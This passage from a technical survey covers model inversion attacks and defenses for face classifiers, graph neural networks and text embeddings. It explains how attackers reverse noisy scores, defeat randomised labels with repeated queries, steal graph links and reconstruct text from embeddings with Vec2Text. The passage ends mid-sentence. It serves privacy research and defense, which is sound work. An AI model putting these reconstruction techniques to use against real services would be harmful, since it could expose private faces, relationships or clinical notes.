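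$$\max_n \; \mathcal{R}\big(x,\, A(\mathrm{softmax}(c+n))\big) \quad \text{with the same top name and } \|n\| \le \epsilon$$

The vector $c$ contains the raw scores, before the softmax function turns them into probabilities, and $\epsilon$ limits the noise $n$. Adding the noise at this stage guarantees that the result is still a valid list of probabilities. The defense repeats these steps for every query, ten times in the tests:

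1. It runs the current scores through $A$ and works out which way to move each raw score to increase the reconstruction error.
2. It moves every raw score by a fixed amount in that direction.
3. If somebody else now has the highest score, it raises the original winner's score to match.
4. It scales the noise down if the total exceeds the limit.

Suppose the first pass lowers the raw scores of Alice and Carol by 0.4, the step size used for FaceScrub, and raises those of Bob and Dan by the same amount. The probabilities become 0.45, 0.44, 0.06 and 0.05. A second pass in the same direction would put Bob ahead, so step 3 would leave Alice and Bob tied at 0.46 if the limit allowed that much noise. The service would still answer "Alice", but a customer who looked at the scores would think the classifier couldn't distinguish them.

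Wen and colleagues report that the defense increased the inverse network's error on FaceScrub almost twentyfold with no loss of accuracy. The attacker's network had two more hidden layers than the defender's copy, so the noise works on networks it wasn't calculated for. The defense was still effective when the attacker knew about it and used adversarial training to adapt to the noise.

The twentyfold increase in error, though far larger than the purifier's fourfold one, probably reflects how badly the noise misled the attacker rather than how little information was left. Because the noise leaves the name unchanged, an attacker can ignore the scores and use the standard picture for each name. In the *Purifier* tests, which used a different classifier, doing so gave an error less than four times the undefended level.

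The provider can also interfere earlier, while the attacker is still training the inverse network. The attacker builds the training set by sending public photographs to the service and pairing them with the scores it returns, so the provider can poison that set by corrupting the scores. This is still an inference-time defense, because the provider changes only its answers, not its classifier. It has no effect on an attacker who trains on names instead of scores.

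### Differentially private replacement of scores

Ye, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *One Parameter Defense*, replace each score at random with a nearby value. The method divides the range from 0 to 1 at the midpoints between neighbouring scores, so that each person gets a separate interval, and picks five evenly spaced candidates in each interval. For the example, the candidates are:

| Person | Score | Interval | Candidates |
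|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.62 | 0.445 to 1 | 0.445, 0.556, 0.667, 0.778, 0.889 |
| Bob | 0.27 | 0.175 to 0.445 | 0.175, 0.229, 0.283, 0.337, 0.391 |
| Carol | 0.08 | 0.055 to 0.175 | 0.055, 0.079, 0.103, 0.127, 0.151 |
| Dan | 0.03 | 0 to 0.055 | 0, 0.011, 0.022, 0.033, 0.044 |

A random draw then favours candidates near the original score. Because the intervals don't overlap, the order of the people never changes. If the draw gives 0.667, 0.283, 0.079 and 0.033, the method converts these values $r_i$ into probabilities with

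$$z_i = \frac{e^{\varepsilon r_i/2}}{\sum_j e^{\varepsilon r_j/2}}$$

With $\varepsilon = 2$, the largest value tested, the customer receives 0.36, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.19. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the smallest, the scores are nearly equal at 0.255, 0.250, 0.248 and 0.247. The flattening gets worse as the number of people grows. In a classifier of 530 people with $\varepsilon = 2$, no one's score can exceed about 0.5%, however high the original score was.

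The formula is also easy to undo. An attacker who knows $\varepsilon$ can estimate the gap between two replaced scores by taking the logarithm of the ratio of the returned scores and multiplying it by $2/\varepsilon$. For Alice and Bob, $20 \times \ln(0.255/0.250)$ is about 0.40, close to the gap of 0.384 between their replaced scores and fairly close to the original gap of 0.35. The flattening hurts the customer more than it hurts this attacker. Only the random draw hides information, and it keeps each score within its own interval.

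The differential privacy guarantee here is weaker than the name suggests. It covers the list of scores, not the training records, and it weakens as the number of classes $k$ grows, because the privacy loss from one answer is $k\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the loss is 1 for ten classes but 53 when the classes are 530 people. Differential privacy also requires that any answer possible for one input be possible for its neighbours. A method that always keeps the top name can't meet this requirement for two neighbouring lists with different top names. The proof by Ye and colleagues compares only lists that produce the same candidates, such as the example and 0.61, 0.28, 0.07, 0.04.

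Repeated queries weaken the privacy guarantee, so Ye and colleagues give a formula for how many times a customer may submit the same input. If each answer has a privacy loss of 1 and the total limit is 5, the formula allows about 430 submissions, while the usual method of adding up the losses allows five. A provider should use the smaller number, because the formula relies on a condition that is necessary but not sufficient for privacy.

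In the tests, the method reduced membership inference to roughly chance, but its effect on inverse networks was much less clear. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, reconstructions got slightly worse on CIFAR-10, where the error rose from 0.392 to 0.426, but slightly better on handwritten digits, where it fell from 0.935 to 0.924, and on pictures of clothing, where it fell from 0.708 to 0.691. Ye and colleagues also tried training the inverse network on the altered scores, but it failed to converge. This is some evidence that the altered scores poison the training, but they don't report trying the same training after reversing the formula.

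### SSD: changing the name as well

Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Stealthy Shield Defense*, present a defense, SSD, that sometimes changes the predicted name. It aims to reduce conditional mutual information, which is how much the answer reveals about a photograph to someone who already knows who is in it:

$$I(X;\hat{Y}\mid Y) = I(X;\hat{Y}) - I(\hat{Y};Y)$$

$X$ is the photograph, $Y$ is the person's true name and $\hat{Y}$ is the classifier's answer. MID penalizes the mutual information $I(X;\hat{Y})$, which includes the information needed to identify the person. SSD subtracts that information from the quantity it minimizes, so in principle it can reduce that quantity to zero and keep the classifier accurate.

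SSD doesn't retrain the classifier. In advance, the defender averages the scores of each person's validation photographs, to get a typical list of scores $q_y$ for each person $y$. For each query, SSD then draws a person at random, nearly always one with a high score, and moves the scores towards that person's typical list. It finds the new list $p$ by solving

$$\min_p \; \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|p-s\|_1 \le b\,H(s)$$

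KL measures how far $p$ is from the typical list, $H(s)$ is the entropy of the original scores, and $b$ sets the strength. Entropy is high when the classifier is unsure, so SSD changes uncertain answers a lot and confident ones very little.

The problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one, and a method called water-filling solves it exactly. The method sorts people by the ratio of their current score to their typical score. It uses half of the permitted change to raise the lowest ratios to a common level, as water fills the lowest steps first, and the other half to lower the highest ratios in the same way.

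In the example, suppose Alice's typical list is 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. The entropy of the original scores is 0.957, so with $b = 0.5$ the scores may change by 0.479 in total. At the usual temperature of 0.1, the random draw picks Alice 96% of the time. When it does, her score rises by 0.239 and the other three fall by a combined 0.239, giving 0.86, 0.07, 0.04 and 0.03.

The draw picks Bob about 3% of the time. When it does, if his typical list is 0.05, 0.90, 0.02 and 0.03, the result is 0.38, 0.51, 0.08 and 0.03, so the service answers "Bob".

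These occasional wrong names must be the protection against label-only attackers, who see only the name. They are most common near the boundary between two people, where the top scores are close together and where BREP-MI sends many of its queries. Ordinary photographs mostly lie further from the boundary. On FaceScrub, SSD lowered the test accuracy of IR-152, a large face classifier, only from 98.2% to 97.0%. On CelebA, accuracy fell further, from 92.1% to 87.1%. SSD takes about half a second to process 51,200 answers on one graphics card.

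### What customers lose

Some customers need calibrated scores: of all the answers with a confidence of 0.8, about 80% should be right. This is what the customer receives for the example photograph under each method:

| Method | Alice | Bob | Carol | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| One decimal place | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Top two only | 0.62 | 0.27 | hidden | hidden |
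| Name only | "Alice" | hidden | hidden | hidden |
| Purification (illustrative) | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Adversarial noise, one step | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Private replacement, $\varepsilon = 2$ | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| SSD, when it draws Alice | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| SSD, when it draws Bob | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

Suppose the office door opens at a confidence of 0.8. With the original scores, Alice would have to try again. With SSD, the door would usually open, even though the classifier's original confidence is unchanged. If the photograph were of a visitor who looks a bit like her, the door would probably open for the visitor too. Private replacement would keep everyone out until the operator lowered the threshold, and adversarial noise would make a fairly clear match look very uncertain.

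Customers can correct some of these distortions. If a defense always changes a given score in the same way, a customer with enough labelled photographs can work out how often the model is right at each returned score and adjust the threshold. That doesn't work well when the change depends on a random draw or on the details of the photograph.

Test accuracy depends only on the top name, so it doesn't measure this damage. The papers also report distortion, the distance between the original and the altered scores. For private replacement on ten classes with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, distortion was 0.948, almost exactly the distance between complete certainty and ten equal scores. The customer therefore gets the name and hardly anything else. Returning only the name would be more honest and would leak less.

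### Attacks that need only the name

An attacker who has the model's weights can bypass all of these defenses. An attacker without the weights can use a label-only attack, such as BREP-MI, by Kahla and colleagues, or the newer LOKT, from *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Knowledge Transfer* (2023). LOKT uses the labels the service returns to train several substitute classifiers, then runs a white-box attack on them, using their scores and gradients in place of those the service withholds.

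Zhuang and colleagues compared these with Mirror and C2FMI, two attacks that search with the help of the scores. They attacked 100 of the 1,000 people in an IR-152 classifier trained on CelebA, using images of 64 by 64 pixels. These are the attack accuracies:

| Attack | What it reads | No defense | Purifier | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Scores | 18.0% | 3.6% | 3.2% |
| C2FMI | Scores | 5.8% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
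| BREP-MI | Name | 26.8% | 22.8% | 1.8% |
| LOKT | Name | 50.2% | 40.2% | 1.2% |

Purifier nearly stopped the two attacks that use scores but made little difference to the two that don't. An attacker who tried only Mirror would conclude that the service was safe, but one who switched to LOKT would succeed 40% of the time. Zhuang and colleagues had to guess some of Purifier's settings, and their version reduced test accuracy from 92.1% to 84.5%, a much larger drop than the original paper reported. A better-tuned Purifier would probably return fewer wrong names, which would help customers but also attackers who use LOKT.

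The first column also shows that hiding the scores is a weak defense by itself. Without any defense, LOKT succeeded far more often than Mirror, even though Mirror had more information. On FaceScrub, LOKT reached 90.2%, compared with 55.2% for Mirror and 50.6% for BREP-MI. On CelebA, BREP-MI reached 26.8%, well below the 76% that Kahla and colleagues reported. The attacker's public images came from a different collection, which may explain the gap, but the two tests also used different target models and evaluators.

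SSD was much more effective against label-only attacks, on both CelebA and FaceScrub. On FaceScrub with the same network, it cut LOKT's accuracy from 90.2% to 15.8% and BREP-MI's from 50.6% to 9.2%. With a VGG-16 network, LOKT still succeeded 24.0% of the time.

Attacks that use scores did better against SSD in other tests. Mirror still reached 32.2% on FaceScrub. On CelebA, RLB-MI fell only from 44% to 21%, so the low CelebA figures in the table understate what a well-chosen attack can do. On larger images (224 by 224 pixels), Zhuang and colleagues tested only Mirror, which fell from 32% to 17%.

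SSD's wrong names also come from a random draw, so an attacker can filter most of them out by sending the same image repeatedly. In the example, a single query returns the wrong name, "Bob", about 3% of the time. If the attacker asks three times and takes the majority answer, it is wrong about once in 400 attempts. Zhuang and colleagues propose computing the random draw from the image itself, so that the same image always gets the same answer. For slightly altered copies of an image, they suggest a locality-sensitive hash, a function that usually gives similar images the same value. They don't test this protection.

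### Limiting and detecting queries

A name from a list of 530 carries 9.05 bits, but BREP-MI uses at most one of them per query because it checks only whether the name is the target's. Its 10,000 to 16,000 queries per person therefore yield at most about two kilobytes. That is very little information for a photograph, so the attack relies on its image prior for the rest.

Because each name reveals so little, a limit on queries is more effective when the service hides the scores. At 100 queries a day, BREP-MI would need 100 to 160 days per person. But the limit has to allow ordinary use. An office where 500 people pass the camera twice a day needs 1,000 queries a day, and an attacker with the same allowance would need only 10 to 16 days per person. Someone with ten such accounts could do it in a day or two, unless the provider can tell that the accounts belong together.

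LOKT uses its queries to train substitute models, and the white-box attack then runs on the attacker's own computer. Once the substitutes are good enough, attacking another person should need few or no further queries. A limit on queries per target would therefore miss most of LOKT's queries, and the provider would have to limit each customer's total queries.

Detection depends on the attack too. BREP-MI sends clusters of similar faces as it probes the area around one image, so a provider could look for customers who submit many near-duplicates. An attacker could hide the clusters by mixing in other photographs or spreading the queries over several accounts. LOKT sends varied faces to train its substitute models, so its queries have no such clusters and may look much like the traffic from a busy camera. Checking for computer-generated faces might catch both attacks, but LOKT's substitutes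 could in principle train on real public photographs.

There is little evidence that detection works. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that a server could block customers who repeat queries, but they don't measure how many attackers this would catch or how many ordinary customers it would block. The label swapper in Purifier includes a simple detector that recognises slightly altered training photographs by comparing each query's scores with stored scores. Yang and colleagues report that it is accurate on FaceScrub for changes smaller than $10^{-10}$ per pixel. One brightness step in an ordinary image file is about 40 million times larger, so saving the photograph again in a compressed format could change it by more than that limit.

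## Graph neural networks: protecting links between nodes

A graph neural network makes predictions about connected things, such as the members of a social network. The connections are often the private part of the data. If a social network trains such a model to spot fraudulent accounts, an attacker may try to recover who is friends with whom. Unlike a face classifier, which doesn't use its training photographs to make predictions once it is trained, a graph model may use the private links for every prediction, so its output can reveal links that aren't encoded in its weights.

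### How a graph network uses links

A graph consists of nodes, such as people, and the links between them. Each node starts with a list of features, and each layer of the network updates every node's list by mixing in the lists of its neighbours. In the common graph convolutional network (GCN), a layer computes

$$H^{(k+1)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\hat{D}^{-1/2}\hat{A}\hat{D}^{-1/2}H^{(k)}W^{(k)}\right)$$

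Each row of $H^{(k)}$ is one node's list at layer $k$, and $W^{(k)}$ contains the layer's weights. The adjacency matrix $A$ has a 1 for every linked pair of nodes and a 0 for every other pair, and $\hat{A}$ adds a link from each node to itself. $\hat{D}$ contains the number of links each node has, and normalizing by these counts keeps well-connected nodes from dominating. ReLU turns negative numbers into zeros. After two layers, a node's prediction depends on its neighbours and their neighbours.

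For graph neural networks, model inversion usually means reconstructing the adjacency matrix $A$, which records the links between nodes. The most common test graph is Cora, which has 2,708 research papers and 5,278 citation links. Each paper's features record which words it contains, and the model predicts the paper's field. Citations are public, so in these tests they only stand in for private links.

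Researchers usually evaluate these attacks by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that an attack gives a random linked pair of nodes a higher score than a random unlinked pair, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

An attack can have a high AUROC even when most of the links it predicts are wrong. Zhou, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Homophily*, report that 81% of Cora's links join papers in the same field. An attacker who guessed that all pairs of papers in the same field are linked would catch 81% of the links and wrongly flag about 18% of the unlinked pairs, giving an AUROC of $(1 + 0.81 - 0.18)/2 = 0.815$. But Cora has 3.66 million unlinked pairs, so the attacker's list would contain about 660,000 wrong pairs and only 4,300 real links.

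### What the attacks need

*Model Inversion Attacks against Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes GraphMI, the standard white-box attack. The attacker has the model's weights and the nodes' features and labels. The attack starts with a graph that has no links, runs the model on it, and follows the gradient to strengthen or weaken each possible link until the predicted labels match the known ones. Two penalties keep the graph sparse and favour links between nodes with similar features. The attack then refines the link strengths with a second network and samples a graph from them.

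On the citation graph Cora, GraphMI reached an AUROC of 0.868, and it still exceeded 0.80 when the attacker knew only 20% of the labels. Much of this success doesn't require the model, since comparing the papers' features alone gave 0.803. On Citeseer, another citation graph, comparing features did better than GraphMI, with an AUROC of 0.889 against 0.878. The model seems to leak most about the links it relies on most. For the 5% of Cora's links that most influenced the model's predictions, GraphMI's AUROC was nearly 1.

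Zhang and colleagues also built two versions of the attack for attackers who see only predicted labels. One estimates gradients from the labels predicted for slightly altered graphs, and reached 0.845 on Cora with 10,000 queries. The other uses reinforcement learning, and reached 0.805 with about 271,000 queries. Both did much worse on a network of political blogs, scoring 0.690 and 0.546, where the white-box attack scored 0.793.

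*Stealing Links from Graph Neural Networks* (2020) describes link stealing, a black-box attack that infers whether two given nodes are linked. A graph neural network mixes the features of linked nodes, so its predictions for them tend to be similar, and the attacker can compare those predictions. The attack has eight versions, depending on whether the attacker has node features, part of the real graph, or a similar graph to practise on. Features and partial graphs can help but aren't essential. *Link Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (2024), which studies networks that can process new graphs, found that prediction scores leak links even to an attacker who knows nothing about the graph's structure.

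*LinkTeller* (2021) describes a more direct attack, in which the attacker changes one node's features and watches which other nodes' predictions change. The attack requires that the attacker can supply the features while the service supplies the private links.

### Hiding real links among false ones

Differential privacy for graphs depends on what counts as one record. **Edge-level privacy** limits how much a single link can affect the result, while **node-level privacy** limits the effect of a whole node, including its features and all its links. The difference is large for people with many links. If Alice has 300 friends, an edge-level $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 guarantees only an $\varepsilon$ of 30 for her whole list of friends, by the same group-privacy argument that applies to multiple photographs of one face.

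The simplest edge-level method is randomised response. Before training, the defender goes through every pair of nodes and flips its entry in the adjacency matrix with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}$$

At an $\varepsilon$ of 4, the flip probability is about 0.018. On Cora, about 5,180 of the 5,278 real links survive, but flipping 1.8% of the 3.66 million unlinked pairs adds about 65,800 false ones. The average paper goes from four neighbours to 52. The same calculation gives these results for other values of $\varepsilon$:

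| $\varepsilon$ | Flip probability | Real links kept | False links added | Share of links that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.269 | 3,860 | 984,000 | 0.4% |
| 4 | 0.018 | 5,180 | 65,800 | 7% |
| 6.5 | 0.0015 | 5,270 | 5,490 | 49% |
| 8 | 0.0003 | 5,280 | 1,230 | 81% |

Protecting links distorts a sparse graph heavily because nearly all pairs of nodes are unlinked, and the noise can add a false link between any of them. But sparsity also makes a large $\varepsilon$ less alarming than usual. Before seeing the noisy graph, an attacker who knows only how many links Cora has would put the odds of a given link at 1 to 693. If the link appears in the noisy graph at an $\varepsilon$ of 4, the odds rise by a factor of $e^4$, or about 55, to 1 to 13, so the link remains deniable. An attacker who starts with better information becomes more certain. If the attacker can already infer odds of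 1 to 10 from the papers' features, seeing the link in the noisy graph makes it about 85% likely to be real.

*Degree-Preserving Randomized Response for Graph Neural Networks under Local Differential Privacy* (Hidano and Murakami, 2022) addresses the large number of false links. In its method, DPRR, each user randomises their own list of friends before sending it, so they don't have to trust a central server with the real list. DPRR then keeps only a random sample of the links on the noisy list. It sets the sampling rate from a noisy count of the user's real friends, so that the number of links, called the node's degree, stays roughly the same.

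If DPRR's sampling brought the noisy Cora graph back to 5,278 links, only about 385 would be real, because sampling removes real and false links at the same rate. Correct degrees are therefore most useful when the task depends on the overall shape of a graph. Hidano and Murakami tested DPRR on graph classification, which assigns one label to a whole graph. A task that depends on which neighbours a node has, such as predicting a paper's field, would probably benefit less.

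A defender can also choose the false links more carefully. Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of changing the training graph: moving one end of a link to a random node, flipping entries at random, and adding links between nodes with similar features. Adding links between similar nodes worked best, reducing GraphMI's AUROC on Cora to 0.60 while lowering the model's accuracy from 80% to 64%. Similar papers often share a field, so a false link between them does less harm to the predictions, and an attack that favours similar pairs is likely to mistake it for a real link. Random rewiring worked poorly because it often joined papers from different fields.

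### Adding noise when neighbours are combined

Instead of changing the links, *GAP* (2022) adds noise when the network combines a node's neighbours. If $h_u$ is the list of numbers for neighbour $u$, the noisy sum for node $v$ is

$$\tilde{h}_v = \sum_{u\in N(v)} h_u + \sigma\,\xi_v, \qquad \|h_u\| \le 1$$

$N(v)$ is the set of $v$'s neighbours and $\xi_v$ is standard normal noise. Each neighbour's vector has length at most 1, so removing a link changes the sum at each end by at most 1, and the combined change is at most $\sqrt{2}$. Removing a person with $D$ links changes $D$ other people's sums, so the combined change can reach $\sqrt{D}$. For 100 links, node-level privacy therefore needs about seven times as much noise as edge-level privacy. Each further round of combining neighbours' vectors uses more of the privacy budget.

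Adding noise to one sum per node, instead of to one entry per pair of nodes, avoids creating tens of thousands of false links. Sparse graphs are still a problem because the noise is the same size for every node. A paper with four neighbours has a sum no longer than 4, while a paper with 100 neighbours can have a sum as long as 100, so the same noise can distort the smaller sum much more.

DP-SGD, which adds noise to the training gradients, has done badly against GraphMI. Zhang and colleagues tested it on Cora with a $\delta$ of 0.00001:

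| Training | Accuracy | AUROC, GraphMI | AUROC, labels only (gradient estimation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| DP-SGD, $\varepsilon = 10$ | 78% | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| DP-SGD, $\varepsilon = 5$ | 65% | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| DP-SGD, $\varepsilon = 1$ | 48% | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The model can't both stay accurate and keep its links private. The stated $\varepsilon$ may also suggest more protection for links than the model provides. DP-SGD limits the gradient from each training record, but one link affects the gradients of several nodes, so a guarantee for each record doesn't automatically apply to each link.

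The 2026 tests in *Beyond Homophily* support the same conclusion. DP-SGD reduced GraphMI's AUROC on Cora to 0.500, but accuracy fell from 75.7% to 31.5%, close to the accuracy of always predicting the largest field. On a small network of Brazilian airports, accuracy fell from 76.9% to 42.3%, and the attack's AUROC rose slightly, from 0.680 to 0.706. *Beyond Homophily* left GAP out of the comparison because GAP's guarantee covers nodes and the tests measured link recovery. This is a weak reason, since limiting what a model reveals about a node also limits what it reveals about that node's links.

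### Training the network to forget links

MC-GPB, from Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *On Strengthening and Defending Graph Reconstruction Attack with Markov Chain Approximation*, penalises the hidden layers for revealing the graph. For a network with $L$ layers, its objective is

$$\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{L}\big[-I(Y;H_i) + \beta_p^i\, I(A;H_i)\big] + \sum_{i=1}^{L-1}\beta_c^i\, I(H_i;H_{i+1})$$

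$I$ is mutual information, $Y$ is the labels, $A$ is the adjacency matrix and $H_i$ is the nodes' lists at layer $i$. The first term rewards information about the labels, and the second penalises information about the links. The third discourages each layer from passing on details the next one doesn't need. The first two terms resemble BiDO's objective for face classifiers, with the private graph in place of the photograph.

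Nobody can compute these quantities exactly from a single graph, so training uses substitutes:

1. It removes a random selection of links at each step, so that the network can't rely on any one of them.
2. It runs the network on the thinned graph and applies the ordinary classification loss.
3. It scores every pair of nodes by the similarity of their lists in each hidden layer, and penalises the network if these scores match the real adjacency matrix. The measure of agreement is a rescaled version of HSIC, the dependence measure in BiDO.
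4. It applies a similar penalty between successive layers, then updates the weights.

The penalty can't remove everything. If the hidden layers keep all the information that links contribute to the labels, then

$$I(A;H\mid X) \ge I(A;Y\mid X)$$

where $X$ stands for the features. The network has to retain at least as much about the links as the labels themselves reveal, just as an accurate face classifier has to retain information about identity.

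Zhou and colleagues compared MC-GPB with two other defenses on Cora, using GraphMI as the attack:

| Defense | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7% | 0.812 |
| Random noise on the outputs | 62.0% | 0.657 |
| DP-SGD | 31.5% | 0.500 |
| MC-GPB | 73.4% | 0.625 |

MC-GPB has by far the best trade-off here, but it does much worse against MC-GRA, a stronger attack by the same researchers. MC-GRA searches for a graph that reproduces whatever the attacker knows about the model's hidden layers, predictions and labels. Given features and labels, it scored 0.896 on the undefended Cora model and 0.892 on the protected one. A simple average of feature and label similarity, which ignores the model, already scored 0.849, so access to the model added little. On a larger citation graph of 8,532 papers, MC-GPB lowered GraphMI's AUROC from 0.828 to 0.533 but MC-GRA's only from 0.891 to 0.848.

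Some of the apparent successes are also doubtful. On a network of US airports, MC-GPB lowered GraphMI's AUROC from 0.769 to 0.300. A score below 0.5 means that the attack tends to rank linked pairs below unlinked ones, so an attacker who reversed the ranking would get 0.700. The problem is worse for Texas, a set of web pages that mostly link to pages of other types. Comparing the hidden layers gave an AUROC of 0.353 without a defense and 0.156 with MC-GPB. Zhou and colleagues count this as a reduction in leakage, but reversing the rankings gives 0.647 and 0.844, so an attacker who knew that these pages rarely link to similar ones would find the protected model easier to exploit than the unprotected one.

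With GPR-GNN, a network designed for graphs whose links often join different classes, MC-GPB reduced MC-GRA's AUROC on Cora from 0.892 to 0.720 when the attacker had features and labels. But the attacker could still reach 0.892 by ignoring the protected model and comparing the features and labels directly, so MC-GPB gave no real protection in this case. A fair test should use whichever of the two attacks scores higher.

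### Filtering what the service returns

A service can return only the top $k$ probabilities for each node. This hides small differences between nodes but keeps the predicted class, which still helps reveal links when linked nodes tend to share a class. On Cora, where the classes are the papers' fields, comparing the model's full scores identified links with an AUROC of 0.712, while comparing the true fields gave 0.815. Returning only the predicted class would therefore still leak a lot if the predictions were accurate. This defense should work better against LinkTeller, because a small change in a neighbour's features often changes the scores without changing the predicted class.

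*GRID* (2025) defends against link stealing by adding noise to the scores so that linked nodes look no more alike than unlinked ones. It keeps the predicted classes, so it also leaves the information in the class names untouched.

Some services release embeddings, the nodes' lists from a hidden layer, for uses such as recommending friends. The provider can add Laplace noise, which is usually small but occasionally large, to every number. For a formal guarantee, the scale of the noise has to be

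$$b = \frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\Delta$ is the largest total change that one link can make to everything released. In a two-layer network, a link between Alice and Bob affects their own embeddings and those of all their neighbours. Noise that would hide the link's effect on Alice's embedding alone is therefore too weak for a release that covers everyone. If the provider publishes a single noisy copy, at least nobody can average the noise away with repeated queries.

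Adding noise to the model's outputs lowered the GraphMI attack's AUROC on Cora to 0.657, but GraphMI's attacker has the model's weights and can skip the noise. On the Brazilian airport network, the attack's AUROC rose with the noise, from 0.680 to 0.713, while the model's accuracy fell from 76.9% to 63.4%.

Explanations can also leak links. A service may tell customers which features or neighbours led to a prediction. A list of neighbours reveals links directly, and a list of features can help an attacker infer them because linked nodes may have similar explanations. The provider can randomise an explanation by flipping some of its yes-or-no entries, as randomised response does with links. This can defeat an attack that relies on explanations, but it does not protect the scores, and it makes the explanations less reliable for customers.

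### When every answer uses the private graph

Matching a defense's stage (training or inference) to the attacker's access usually assumes that the secret is in the model's weights. In a graph service, the secret is the links between nodes, and the server can also add those links to each query as input.

Suppose a one-layer network replaces each person's number with the average of their own number and their friends' numbers. Alice's friends are Bob and Carol. If an attacker raises Bob's number by 0.3, Alice's result rises by 0.1. If the attacker raises Dan's number instead, her result doesn't change, so the attacker learns that Dan isn't her friend. The attack works even if the company trained the network entirely on a public graph and the weights contain nothing about Alice. A deeper network also passes on changes from friends of friends, but these effects are usually weaker, so the attacker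 can look for the strongest ones.

When the server supplies the graph, a customer with black-box access can learn more than a thief who has the weights but not the graph. The thief can try GraphMI, which depends on what the weights encode about the links, but can't run LinkTeller without a server that supplies those links. If customers submit their own graphs, the thief can learn more than the customer, because the service no longer uses the private training graph and any leak about it has to come from the weights.

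A training-time defense therefore protects a live service only if the protection also applies when the service makes predictions. With randomised response, the company has to both train on the noisy graph and use it to answer queries, because answering with the real links would expose them to LinkTeller. With GAP, it has to use noisy sums for predictions too. MC-GPB is less certain to help, because Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that its penalty covers only attacks that measure how similar nodes look, while LinkTeller measures how one node affects another.

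An inference-time defense can help here without changing the weights. The server can add noise while it combines neighbours, so the customer never sees the result without noise. As with noisy scores, an attacker could average the noise away if the server draws new noise for every answer. Storing one noisy sum per person prevents this as long as the features stay the same, but if a customer submits new features, the server has to compute new sums and use more of the privacy budget.

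## Text, embeddings and models split between device and server

Suppose a hospital converts its clinical notes into embeddings (lists of numbers that a search engine can compare) and stores them with an outside company. Someone who copies that database can try to reconstruct the notes. The model that produced the embeddings may never have been trained on hospital records, in which case cleaner training data or DP-SGD would not protect these patients. The hospital can't withhold the embeddings, because the search engine needs them to work.

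Attackers also recover prompts that an operator hides from users, and photographs that a phone has partly processed before sending them to a server. In all these cases the secret is an input. The defender has to train the model to reveal less in its output, or alter the output afterwards, while keeping it useful to the recipient.

### How an attacker turns an embedding back into text

An embedding model places texts with similar meanings close together. GTR-base, an open model used in many of these experiments, represents each text as 768 numbers. To search, the system embeds the query and returns the documents with the nearest embeddings.

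The best-known attack is Vec2Text, from Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*. The attacker trains two networks on about five million texts and their embeddings, then works on a stolen embedding like this:

1. The first network writes a guess at the text.
2. The attacker runs the guess through the same embedding model and compares the result with the stolen embedding.
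3. The second network reads the guess, both embeddings and the difference between them, and writes a better guess.
4. The attacker repeats the last two steps, up to 50 times in the strongest version.

Vec2Text, which reconstructs text from embeddings through successive guesses, recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly (a token is a word or part of one). For a sentence about a German glass artist, its first guess had the wrong birth date and town, and its fourth was exact. It also recovered 89% of the full names in clinical notes to which invented names had been added.

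*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (Seputis, Li and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the main result, with 94% exact recovery at 32 tokens. For texts of about 81 tokens and a different embedding model, exact recovery was only 8%. The attack also recovered 36% of easy passwords and 4% of hard ones, although passwords have little meaning for an embedding to capture.

Newer commercial models are still vulnerable. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained Vec2Text on OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. It recovered 24.5% of short general instructions and 47.4% of short health-related ones, compared with 11.1% and 14.8% for GTR-base. They allowed only five rounds of correction, and more rounds would probably recover more. The health-related texts were instructions with repetitive wording, not clinical notes, which may have made them easier to recover.

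### Noise, rounding and search quality

The simplest defense adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every number in the embedding. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* measured its effect on GTR-base. Search quality is measured by nDCG@10, which scores the ranking of the top ten results from 0 to 1. BLEU scores how many word sequences the recovered text shares with the original, from 0 to 100.

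| Noise $\sigma$ | Search quality | BLEU of recovered text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.302 | 80.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.302 | 72.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.296 | 10.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.1 |

At 0.01, search loses 2% of its quality and the attack loses 87% of its BLEU score. A short calculation suggests why. Noise of 0.01 moves the whole vector by about $0.01\sqrt{768} \approx 0.28$, which is a lot for a vector of length 1. But search uses only the dot product of a query and a document, and most of the noise points in directions that don't affect it. If both vectors have length 1 and both carry noise, the standard deviation of the change in their score is

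$$\sqrt{2\sigma^2 + 768\,\sigma^4}$$

This is 0.014 when $\sigma$ is 0.01, and 0.31 when $\sigma$ is 0.1, which is enough to swamp the differences between documents.

The original test used an attack trained only on clean embeddings. In *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) built DAEI, an attack for noisy embeddings. They assume that the service adds fresh noise to every embedding, including those of the attacker's guesses. Vec2Text's correction step then compares two noisy vectors, and as the guess improves, noise makes up more of the difference between them.

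DAEI cleans both vectors first, with a network $h$ that never needs to see a clean embedding. For a noisy embedding $y$ of $d$ numbers, $h$ trains on Stein's unbiased risk estimate:

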